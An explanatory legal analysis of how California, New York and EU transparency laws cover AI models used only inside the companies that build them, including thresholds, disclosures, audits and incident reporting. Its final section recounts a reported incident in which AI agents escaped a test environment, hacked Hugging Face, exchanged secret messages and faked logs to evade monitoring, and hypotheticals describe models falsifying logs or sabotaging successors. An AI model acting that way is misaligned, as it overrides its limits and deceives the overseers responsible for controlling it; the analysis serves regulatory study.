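# How California, New York and EU transparency laws treat AI models used inside the companies that build them

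## What internal deployment is and when each law applies to it

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. Rules about AI products usually start to apply at release, when a company first lets outsiders use a model. But a company's own staff can use a model well before release, and the company may never release it. Three sets of rules cover some of this internal use: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; and the European Union's AI Act, together with a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose models.

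Internal deployment means that a company makes an AI model available for work only within the company. The state laws call this "internal use." Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, explains that it can be a stage before release or last for the model's whole life, and that the work can range from helping the legal department to running long research projects with little supervision. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic gave its staff snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training.

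The public reaches a released model through a chat window or a programming interface, behind filters that the company has built against misuse. Staff may work with a version that lacks some of those filters, and a snapshot used before training ends cannot have gone through the tests that the company runs on the final version. An internal model may also have much wider permissions. To do AI research, it needs computing power and access to the company's code, and, as Pistillo notes, it may need information about the company's own security and oversight mechanisms. Before a release, employees are almost the only people who can notice a problem, and they do not watch all of the model's work, whereas after a release large numbers of outsiders probe the model and publish what they find.

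METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimated in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, a figure that Pistillo quotes. Some gaps are longer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that charts Anthropic published in December 2026 end with three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest released model.

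Even in two months, companies can work on building the next model. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. An early case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. Google used it to make its data centres, chip designs and AI training more efficient, including the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve uses.

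Suppose a company had revenue of $5 billion last year. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 computing operations, and for six months it has used that model only to automate its own AI research. Nobody outside the company has access to the model. The staff who use it work in San Francisco, New York and Dublin.

### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, then signed a narrower one, SB 53, on September 29, 2025 (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendment of March 27, 2026 copied most of California's definitions and duties (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The RAISE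 Act applies from January 1, 2027.

Both laws use two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material modification. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, the category with most of the duties that matter for internal use. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill behind the March amendment, uses the same two figures. The example company's model used three times the compute threshold, and the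 company's revenue is ten times the revenue threshold.

Release plays a smaller part in these definitions than one might expect. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model for which it intends to use enough computing power, so coverage starts before there is anything to release, or even to use. (The model itself is a slightly different matter. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading a snapshot that staff start using at 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model yet.)

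Release does matter to whether a company has "deployed" a model, which both laws define as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company's own employees are not a third party in any ordinary sense, so in-house use is not deployment. Lending the model to an outside firm mainly so that the firm can help develop or evaluate it is not deployment either. A company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so the example company does not have to publish one for this model. It must still publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of any risk assessments of internal use, and report certain incidents, because these other main duties do not depend on deployment.

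The state laws apply in part to internal deployment, contrary to the broadest version of the criticism. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. But critics are right that the one public report on each particular model isn't due until the model is released, and some models may never be.

The two laws differ slightly in territorial reach. New York's applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's has no express territorial limit, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not reach beyond the state. The example company has staff using the model in both states, so both laws cover it, though New York's applies only to any part of the six months that falls after January 1, 2027. Without the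 New York office, a purely internal model built and run in San Francisco might have no connection with New York, so that state's law might not apply. A released model would still reach New York through its customers.

Congress could preempt both laws, meaning that a federal statute would override them. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, and Cooley advised companies that both laws stay in force until Congress or the courts act. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as states that had enacted frontier AI laws. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) discussed how California should implement SB 53. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that neither Congress nor the courts had acted by December 2026, so a company with staff in New York has to prepare for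 January 1.

### Models that stay under the threshold

The computing threshold looks less reliable than the revenue threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The company disclosed this on December 4, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Many of the models used far fewer operations, according to remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported by 机器之心.

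If most of a leading company's models fall below the threshold, the definition has a large gap. Whether they do depends partly on which stages of training are counted. Anthropic's figure apparently covers more than pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification by McCandlish that the figure also includes reinforcement learning and the rest of the training after pretraining. The statute counts these later stages too.

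The two counts may still differ for models built from earlier ones. Under the statute, a developer that modifies an earlier model must include that model's training in the total. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later uses 5 × 10^25 more to turn it into a new version. Each run is under the threshold, but the new version totals 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's figure as the computing for a single training run, which would be the narrower count. If that is accurate, some of the models in question could be over the statutory threshold.

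Anthropic very probably stays covered either way. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, reads the statement as consistent with the company's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the duties apply to frontier models, so a smaller model at the same company, however capable, needs no assessment of its internal use under these laws, and California only encourages developers to report incidents that involve it.

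Capability per operation also keeps rising. Nesov guesses that the training improvements that became available in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in computing power. If so, the example company could rebuild its model using 10^26 operations instead of 3 × 10^26. Under the law, a frontier model must be trained with *more* than 10^26 operations, so the rebuilt model would not qualify, even with the same abilities and the same job. The company would still be a frontier developer because it trained the old model.

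New York's original act partly addressed this problem by also covering models that a developer derives from a frontier model by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, usually larger model. Cooley notes that the March 2026 amendment dropped that clause to match California.

There is still a decent case for the compute threshold. A developer knows its computing budget before training starts, whereas a threshold based on capabilities could not apply until there was a model to test. The California Legislature also expected to revisit the matter. It warned in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation. But the drafters seem to have had only such models in mind, and Anthropic's disclosure concerns models at the frontier. New York's regulator can propose a fix in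 the annual reports it must produce from January 2028.

### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains no express rule on internal deployment comparable to California's. It grew out of EU product-safety law, and whether it applies depends on whether a product has reached the EU market or entered use in the EU. Pistillo argues that internal deployment usually meets that test, but calls the question open. The argument rests on the difference between a model, which is the trained network by itself, and a system, which is one or more models together with the software, interfaces and permissions that let people use the models and let the models act.

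Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place a system on the EU market or put one into service in the EU, wherever the companies have their seat. For general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. On a quick reading, then, a company that keeps its model to itself has done nothing to bring the model under the Act. Pistillo gets past this in four steps:

1. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act has no definition of "supply", which Pistillo takes to mean making available. A company that opens an internal research agent to its staff in the EU has therefore put a system into service.
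2. Internal deployment of a general-purpose model nearly always involves a system. A bare model cannot run experiments or edit code; somebody has to connect it to tools and computing power, as Google did with AlphaEvolve.
3. Recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory passages before the articles) covers a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service. In that case the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
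4. The model has therefore met the condition in Article 2(1)(a), and the Act's duties for models apply in addition to those for systems.

Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act excluded in-house general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but exempt those with the greatest potential for harm.

A shorter argument has some official support. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. The Act defines placing on the market as a first supply for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo still finds the four-step argument more persuasive, because reading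 the definition this broadly leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they were the most direct official statement that Pistillo cited in May 2026.

The objections vary a good deal in strength. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. This is about work done *on* a model, and it does little for a company whose staff already do their work *with* one. (The line blurs when a company does both at once. Anthropic described its early Opus 4.6 snapshots as being for "provisional internal use and evaluation".)

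Article 2(6) looks more promising for a company that automates research. It exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately. Pistillo bases the distinction on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research means work in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw would be scientific, and finding ways to use the processors that train commercial models more efficiently would be product-oriented. The analogy is loose, as Pistillo admits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research despite its enormous scale, and the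 EU's data-protection regulation interprets scientific research broadly, including privately funded work and technological development. Still, the example company would struggle to argue that a model used to help build its next commercial model is solely for scientific research.

Recital 97 also contains an exemption, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and that do not affect people's rights. (The Commission's "internal processes" example presumably concerns processes that fail this test.) The example company could argue that it could build its next product without the model, only more slowly. A regulator could answer that once the model does most of the research, the product depends on it. A better answer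 is that, under Recital 97, general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the capabilities for that category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The example company's model took thirty times that many.

Article 3(63) is the most serious obstacle, at least for a model used only for this purpose. It excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market, and unlike Article 2(6) it is not limited to *scientific* research. Pistillo's reasoning implies that this exclusion ends once the company builds the model into an internal system, because doing so already counts as placing it on the market. But that rule in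 Recital 97 is for providers of general-purpose models, and the company can respond that a model used only for research never became one. Each reading assumes its own answer to which provision applies first. If the company is right, the passage on systemic risk does not help the regulator, since it also concerns only general-purpose models.

The company has an advantage because Article 3(63) is an operative provision, while the rule about building a model into a system appears only in a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret provisions but not to override them. The regulator can reply that the exclusion is meant for research leading up to a model's own launch, not for six months of service as an automated researcher. Pistillo's reading seems better for internal models that do general office or product work. For a model that does only AI research, either reading could be right.

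For the example company, much also depends on the Dublin office. If researchers there log in to the system, the company has put it into service in the EU, on Pistillo's reading. If the company cuts off their access and runs everything from San Francisco, the first of the four steps fails. Article 2(1)(c) might still apply, because it covers systems run abroad whose output is used in the EU, and the Dublin staff may well use this system's output. But Recital 97 has no rule about output, so the argument that the duties for *models* would also apply is much weaker.

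This matters most for a model that the company never releases. Once a company places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life, including during development before release. A company that plans to launch in Europe therefore has reason to comply from the start, however the dispute over internal deployment is resolved. If the example company uses its model only for research, it can at least argue that it has no EU obligations for that model.

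## What developers must assess and disclose about internal use

California and New York require a company that uses a frontier model internally to publish a safety policy, called the frontier AI framework. The framework covers all the company's frontier models but doesn't have to name any of them. The company must also send each state confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

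### The published framework

Section 22757.12 of SB 53 lists ten subjects for the framework, and three directly concern models that the public may never see. Under (a)(4), the company must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Under (a)(7), it must describe how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from tampering or theft by outsiders or its own staff. Under (a)(10), it must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

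The company decides what to promise on each subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, says the bill sets no particular standards. But the company must comply with its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that transparency alone is not enough, acknowledges that the law makes developers accountable for their commitments.

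One drawback is that companies have a reason to make few promises, or vague ones. They can also change their promises later. If the example company promises outside tests before any model gets access to its training cluster, then finds that the tests are slowing down its research, it can drop the promise as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects as California's law. It requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California's law only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. That wording might help New York reject a vague framework, though most companies will probably write one document for both states.

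A large developer's transparency report on a model must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The example company does not have to publish this report while it keeps the model in-house. If it later releases the model, it will have to summarise the "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" that it made under its framework. Read literally, this wording could cover the earlier assessments of internal use. The bill's history suggests that it does not, because the legislature deliberately removed those assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

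### Who sees the internal-use summaries

Under subdivision (d), the company must summarise "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from internal use. It sends these summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the summaries go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule.

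The word "any" creates a weakness because neither law sets a minimum frequency for assessments. The company's own framework sets how often they happen. If it provides for one a year, the company could argue that it has nothing to summarise in the other three quarters.

Few people will read California's internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a "specific need to know", and they are exempt from public-records requests. Section 22757.13(e) allows the state to send incident reports and employees' whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention the summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) discusses this power as though it covered them too. The annual report required by subdivision (g) is about incidents and does not include the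 summaries.

Only the Attorney General can sue a company over its summaries, but SB 53 does not expressly give that office a right to see them. The office's lawyers might count as people with a need to know.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to address opponents' concerns removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The amendments also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

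California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on public access to official records. The legislature's stated reason was that publishing some of the information in these documents might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. Its finding does not mention trade secrets. Safety is a good reason to withhold an account of how a model got past the company's monitoring, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of companies that filed a summary last year. SB 53 already requires anonymised, aggregated figures for incidents, and the legislature could have required the same for these summaries.

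New York lets the information travel further within government. Its office may send summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Its annual report can include any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which leaves room for anonymised findings from the summaries. (The public-records exemption seems to contain a drafting slip. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, whereas the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since the office must provide a confidential way to submit them.)

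### Model Reports and the risks that count

Measure 1.2 of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign the Code to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". Kwon and Casper explain that certain changes call for a new evaluation, including changes in the computing power used to train or run the model and in its affordances, meaning its tools and permissions. Evaluating after such changes suits internal models better than a quarterly schedule, because a company can give a model new permissions at any time.

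The detailed results go into a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained access to more tools. But the company doesn't have to submit the report until it places the model on the market. Until then, according to Kwon and Casper, regulators mainly have the company's safety framework, which is a "high-level description" of its processes, and they cannot see what a particular internal model can do.

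That conclusion depends on the scope dispute. If Pistillo is right that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should be due at that point too. Kwon and Casper accept Pistillo's argument when they discuss which models the Act covers, but then treat internal models as if they had never been placed on the market. The two positions are consistent only if "placing on the market" has a narrower meaning in the Code than in the Act.

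The EU rules also cover more kinds of risk. Signatories to the Code must consider a model's capability to automate AI research and development as a possible source of systemic risk. SB 53 does not list this capability in its definition of catastrophic risk, which must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

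A company could still have to consider it indirectly. The definition covers the risk that using "a frontier model" will contribute to a disaster involving "a frontier model", and the two need not be the same model. Suppose the example company's research model could plant a flaw in its successor that later helps the successor escape control. That risk arguably falls under the definition if it is foreseeable and material. But SB 53 does not require the company to measure or disclose how much the model speeds up AI research.

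### One quarter at the example company

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the laws: their scope is unclear, their checkpoints are fixed while internal systems keep changing, and regulators lack the information to find out what companies are running. Suppose the example company's model is in use from January to March 2027, when both state laws apply.

In January, thirty researchers use the model to propose experiments, and the safety team assesses it. It is unclear whether this is "extensive" use, because neither California nor New York defines the word. The company could define it in its framework as use by more than half the staff. The review in (a)(4) would then never take place, even if those thirty people did most of the company's research.

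This gap is smaller than Kwon and Casper suggest. They describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations, but that threshold appears only in the item on reviewing risks before a decision. The duties to describe how the company manages internal-use risk and to send summaries apply without it. New York's office could also define extensive use, since it has a general power to make rules under the act. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services an express power to make regulations only for accepting federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's.

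In February, the company fine-tunes the model every day on its own code, lets it start training runs and has several copies work together. Each change looks minor, but by the end of the month the model can do far more than it could when the safety team assessed it. Kwon and Casper give a similar example and note that the company decides which changes are big enough to matter. They point to (a)(6), which requires a company to explain in its framework when a modified model requires new disclosures.

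The disclosures in (a)(6) are those in the transparency report, which is due only on deployment. SB 53 therefore doesn't expressly require a company to decide in advance which changes to an internal model call for a new assessment. A careful company would include such a rule under (a)(10), and would then have to follow it. Under the EU Code, if it applied, giving an internal model permission to start training runs should prompt a reassessment, but the company itself judges whether it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds.

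At the end of March, the company sends both states a summary of January's assessment, which describes a model that could not start training runs. Both laws ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Leaving out February's changes might break that rule, so the company has some reason to mention them. But if it didn't, the officials reading the summary would be unlikely to notice. Neither law expressly lets them demand the underlying test results, although New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements through its rulemaking.

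New York identifies the companies by requiring large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew every two years and pay a share of the office's costs, and the office publishes a list of registered developers. The required details are the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the register will not show which models it uses internally. California has no register, which probably matters less than it seems because companies with this much revenue and computing power are hard to miss, though their unreleased models are much easier to overlook.

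Developers can reasonably reply that research and use overlap, since a researcher who asks the model to design an experiment is also finding out how good it is. Kwon and Casper concede that there is no clean line between the two. The law would have to exempt enough research to avoid burdening useful experiments, without letting companies call everything research. Kwon and Casper suggest, among other options, basing duties on what the model does, such as whether it does work that the company relies on or work that gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. The example company's model would meet both tests by February, but the regulator would still have to rely on the company's description of that work. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, though a company could reach it by doing a lot of harmless work.

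Trade secrets and security are stronger objections to publishing details than to showing them to an inspector. A full set of test results could help competitors, and an unreleased model may be a more valuable target for thieves than any model on sale. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they start testing, as Kwon and Casper point out. AI regulators could do something similar if they had secure facilities and enough staff who could interpret the results. That would cost money, and a badly protected state archive would create a new security risk.

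### Audits and penalties

Illinois has added the outside check that California dropped, in a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* otherwise follows the California and New York model closely and repeats the phrase "use it extensively internally".

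From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, but can't make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

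Illinois also requires quarterly internal-use summaries. An auditor could presumably compare a summary with the assessment behind it, and so might catch the omission in the example company's March filing. For internal models, the audit is the most useful addition in any of the three state laws. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass without doing much about the risks.

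The law also applies only to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. The example company has no office there. If it sells a different frontier model to customers in Illinois, it will need an auditor, but it might argue that the audit does not cover the internal model.

Some objections to audits are practical. The Republican leader in the state senate complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then tightened the rules on who qualifies, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The industry group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That worry is fair when a company's promises are vague, but an auditor can check without much subjectivity whether the company ran the tests it promised. Finding auditors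 may be harder. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

Whether the other states will follow is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that legislators in California and New York included outside evaluation in their bills and then removed it. On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and for transparency about automated AI research. The testing requirement is still a proposal, but *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, also mentions two new laws, one that sets up a framework for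 independent verification organisations and one that creates a register of AI auditors.

There is little evidence on how well SB 53 worked in its first year. The Carnegie report, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives advice on implementing the law rather than scoring companies' compliance. It describes the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. For internal models, California has so far relied on companies' claims much more than it has checked them. The report says California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. It concludes that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

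AEI's October report defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument against telling companies exactly how to test their models, but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor can hold a company to promises that the company wrote and can update.

Penalties are low in all three states. The amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the example company, with annual revenue of $5 billion, those maximums are 0.02% and 0.06% of a year's revenue. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The example company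 could be fined up to $150 million, if the Act covers its model.

Kwon and Casper suggest scaling fines to revenue, or stopping a company from releasing models until it shows that it has followed the rules internally. Either penalty would strengthen the state laws. But someone has to discover a violation first, and if the model is internal, that will often be an employee.

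## Which incidents must be reported, and which are missed

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The duty covers all of a company's frontier models, including those it never releases. But three of the four kinds require actual harm, so a company can lose control of an internal model without having to report it.

### The four kinds of incident

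The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

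If thieves copy the weights of the example company's research model, the company has no duty to report the theft unless somebody gets hurt as a result, even if it discovers the theft the same night. By the time somebody is hurt, the thieves may have had the model for months, and the company may never learn that its model was involved. Financial damage counts towards the reporting duty only as part of a catastrophe, which means more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

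Deception is the only category that can cover a warning sign before anyone is harmed. If, during ordinary research, the example company's model falsifies the logs its overseers read, the episode probably meets the first two conditions: the model deceived its developer, and it did so outside a test for deception. The company must then decide whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives no baseline for the increase, which could be measured against the company's last assessment of the same model or against the risk from AI models in general.

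According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in September 2025 narrowed SB 53 by limiting "certain categories" of incident to those that actually result in harm. The committee's summary does not name the categories, but they are probably weight theft and loss of control, which now count only if they result in death or injury. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying. SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers still has a wider definition, which includes weight theft that damages property.

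The narrower list fits poorly with SB 53's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A model that escapes without hurting anyone is good evidence of such capabilities. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally. A court could therefore read the deception category broadly, though it could not ignore the words "death or bodily injury".

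### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

New York's law defines the same four kinds of incident as California's, in almost the same words, but gives companies much less time to report them. Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm.

| | When the clock starts | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
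| New York | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |

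When the deadline starts running can matter as much as its length. Suppose an engineer at the example company finds altered logs, and the safety team needs three weeks to confirm that the model altered them to avoid monitoring. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only at the end of the three weeks, which would give it more than a month from finding the logs to report it. In New York, the 72 hours might start in the first week, once the company had enough evidence for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

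California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The company must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the rule is poorly drafted, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a loss of control doesn't qualify as one until it has caused an injury. If a model has escaped and is about to injure someone for the first time, the 24-hour duty doesn't apply unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the definition requires, though any sensible company would call the police anyway.

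Each state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The answers could eventually show how many reportable incidents happen before a model is released, or involve models that are never released. Members of the public can also file reports, though officials don't have to review them.

In the EU, Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report these incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the Code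 also promise to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The EU definition covers much smaller harms than California's. One serious injury is enough, and property damage can be far below $1 billion. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even by the model itself. But Article 3(49) does not list such breaches separately, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the four results. The EU has no equivalent of the American deception category, so if a model misleads its overseers and nothing else happens, there is probably no serious incident.

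Commitment 9 applies throughout a model's life, so it should cover incidents that happen before release if the company is going to put the model on the EU market. If a model stays in-house permanently, whether the commitment applies depends on whether internal deployment brings a model under the Act, which is still disputed.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in search of the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. It later added that one was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release. Another was GPT-5.6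 Sol, a commercial model.

The internal model drove most of the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its agents (copies of the model working on separate tasks) took control of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

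At a state Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local's account of the hearing does not include the reason, but most of it is easy to infer. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but loss of control and weight theft count only if they cause death or injury, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. The hack also involved two types of conduct from the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, but there is no sign that it caused anything close to $1 billion in damage.

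The deception category is a much closer call. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to an independent investigation that Mission Local cites. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. The statute excludes such deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking of specified software and did not ask the models to deceive it, and some of the unauthorised communication began earlier, during training. Mission Local describes a broader exclusion that covers any incident during an evaluation, which would exclude most of what happened in July.

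The remaining requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the state probably found missing. In the state's favour, the agents were pursuing a narrow goal with reduced safeguards, and did limited damage. But the argument for requiring a report was stronger than Snow's answer suggests. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that, without proper safeguards, AI agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks as one of the routes to catastrophe, and these agents had just carried one out against a real company.

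There is one more possible obstacle. OpenAI described the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not establish that its training took more than 10^26 operations. If the model was below that threshold, SB 53 would only have encouraged OpenAI to report the internal model's conduct. The fact that the model was internal would not have mattered. (It is debatable whether training and testing a model amounts to "internal use", but that affects only the answer on the form.)

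SB 53 has no rule on whose knowledge within a company counts as discovery, and the dates in this case show why that matters. One OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant those observations were. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on July 19. If the incident had been reportable and the deadline had been counted from July 19, California would have required a report by August 3, well after OpenAI's public statement. If the team's observations in May had counted as discovery of a reportable incident, the deadline would have passed by mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

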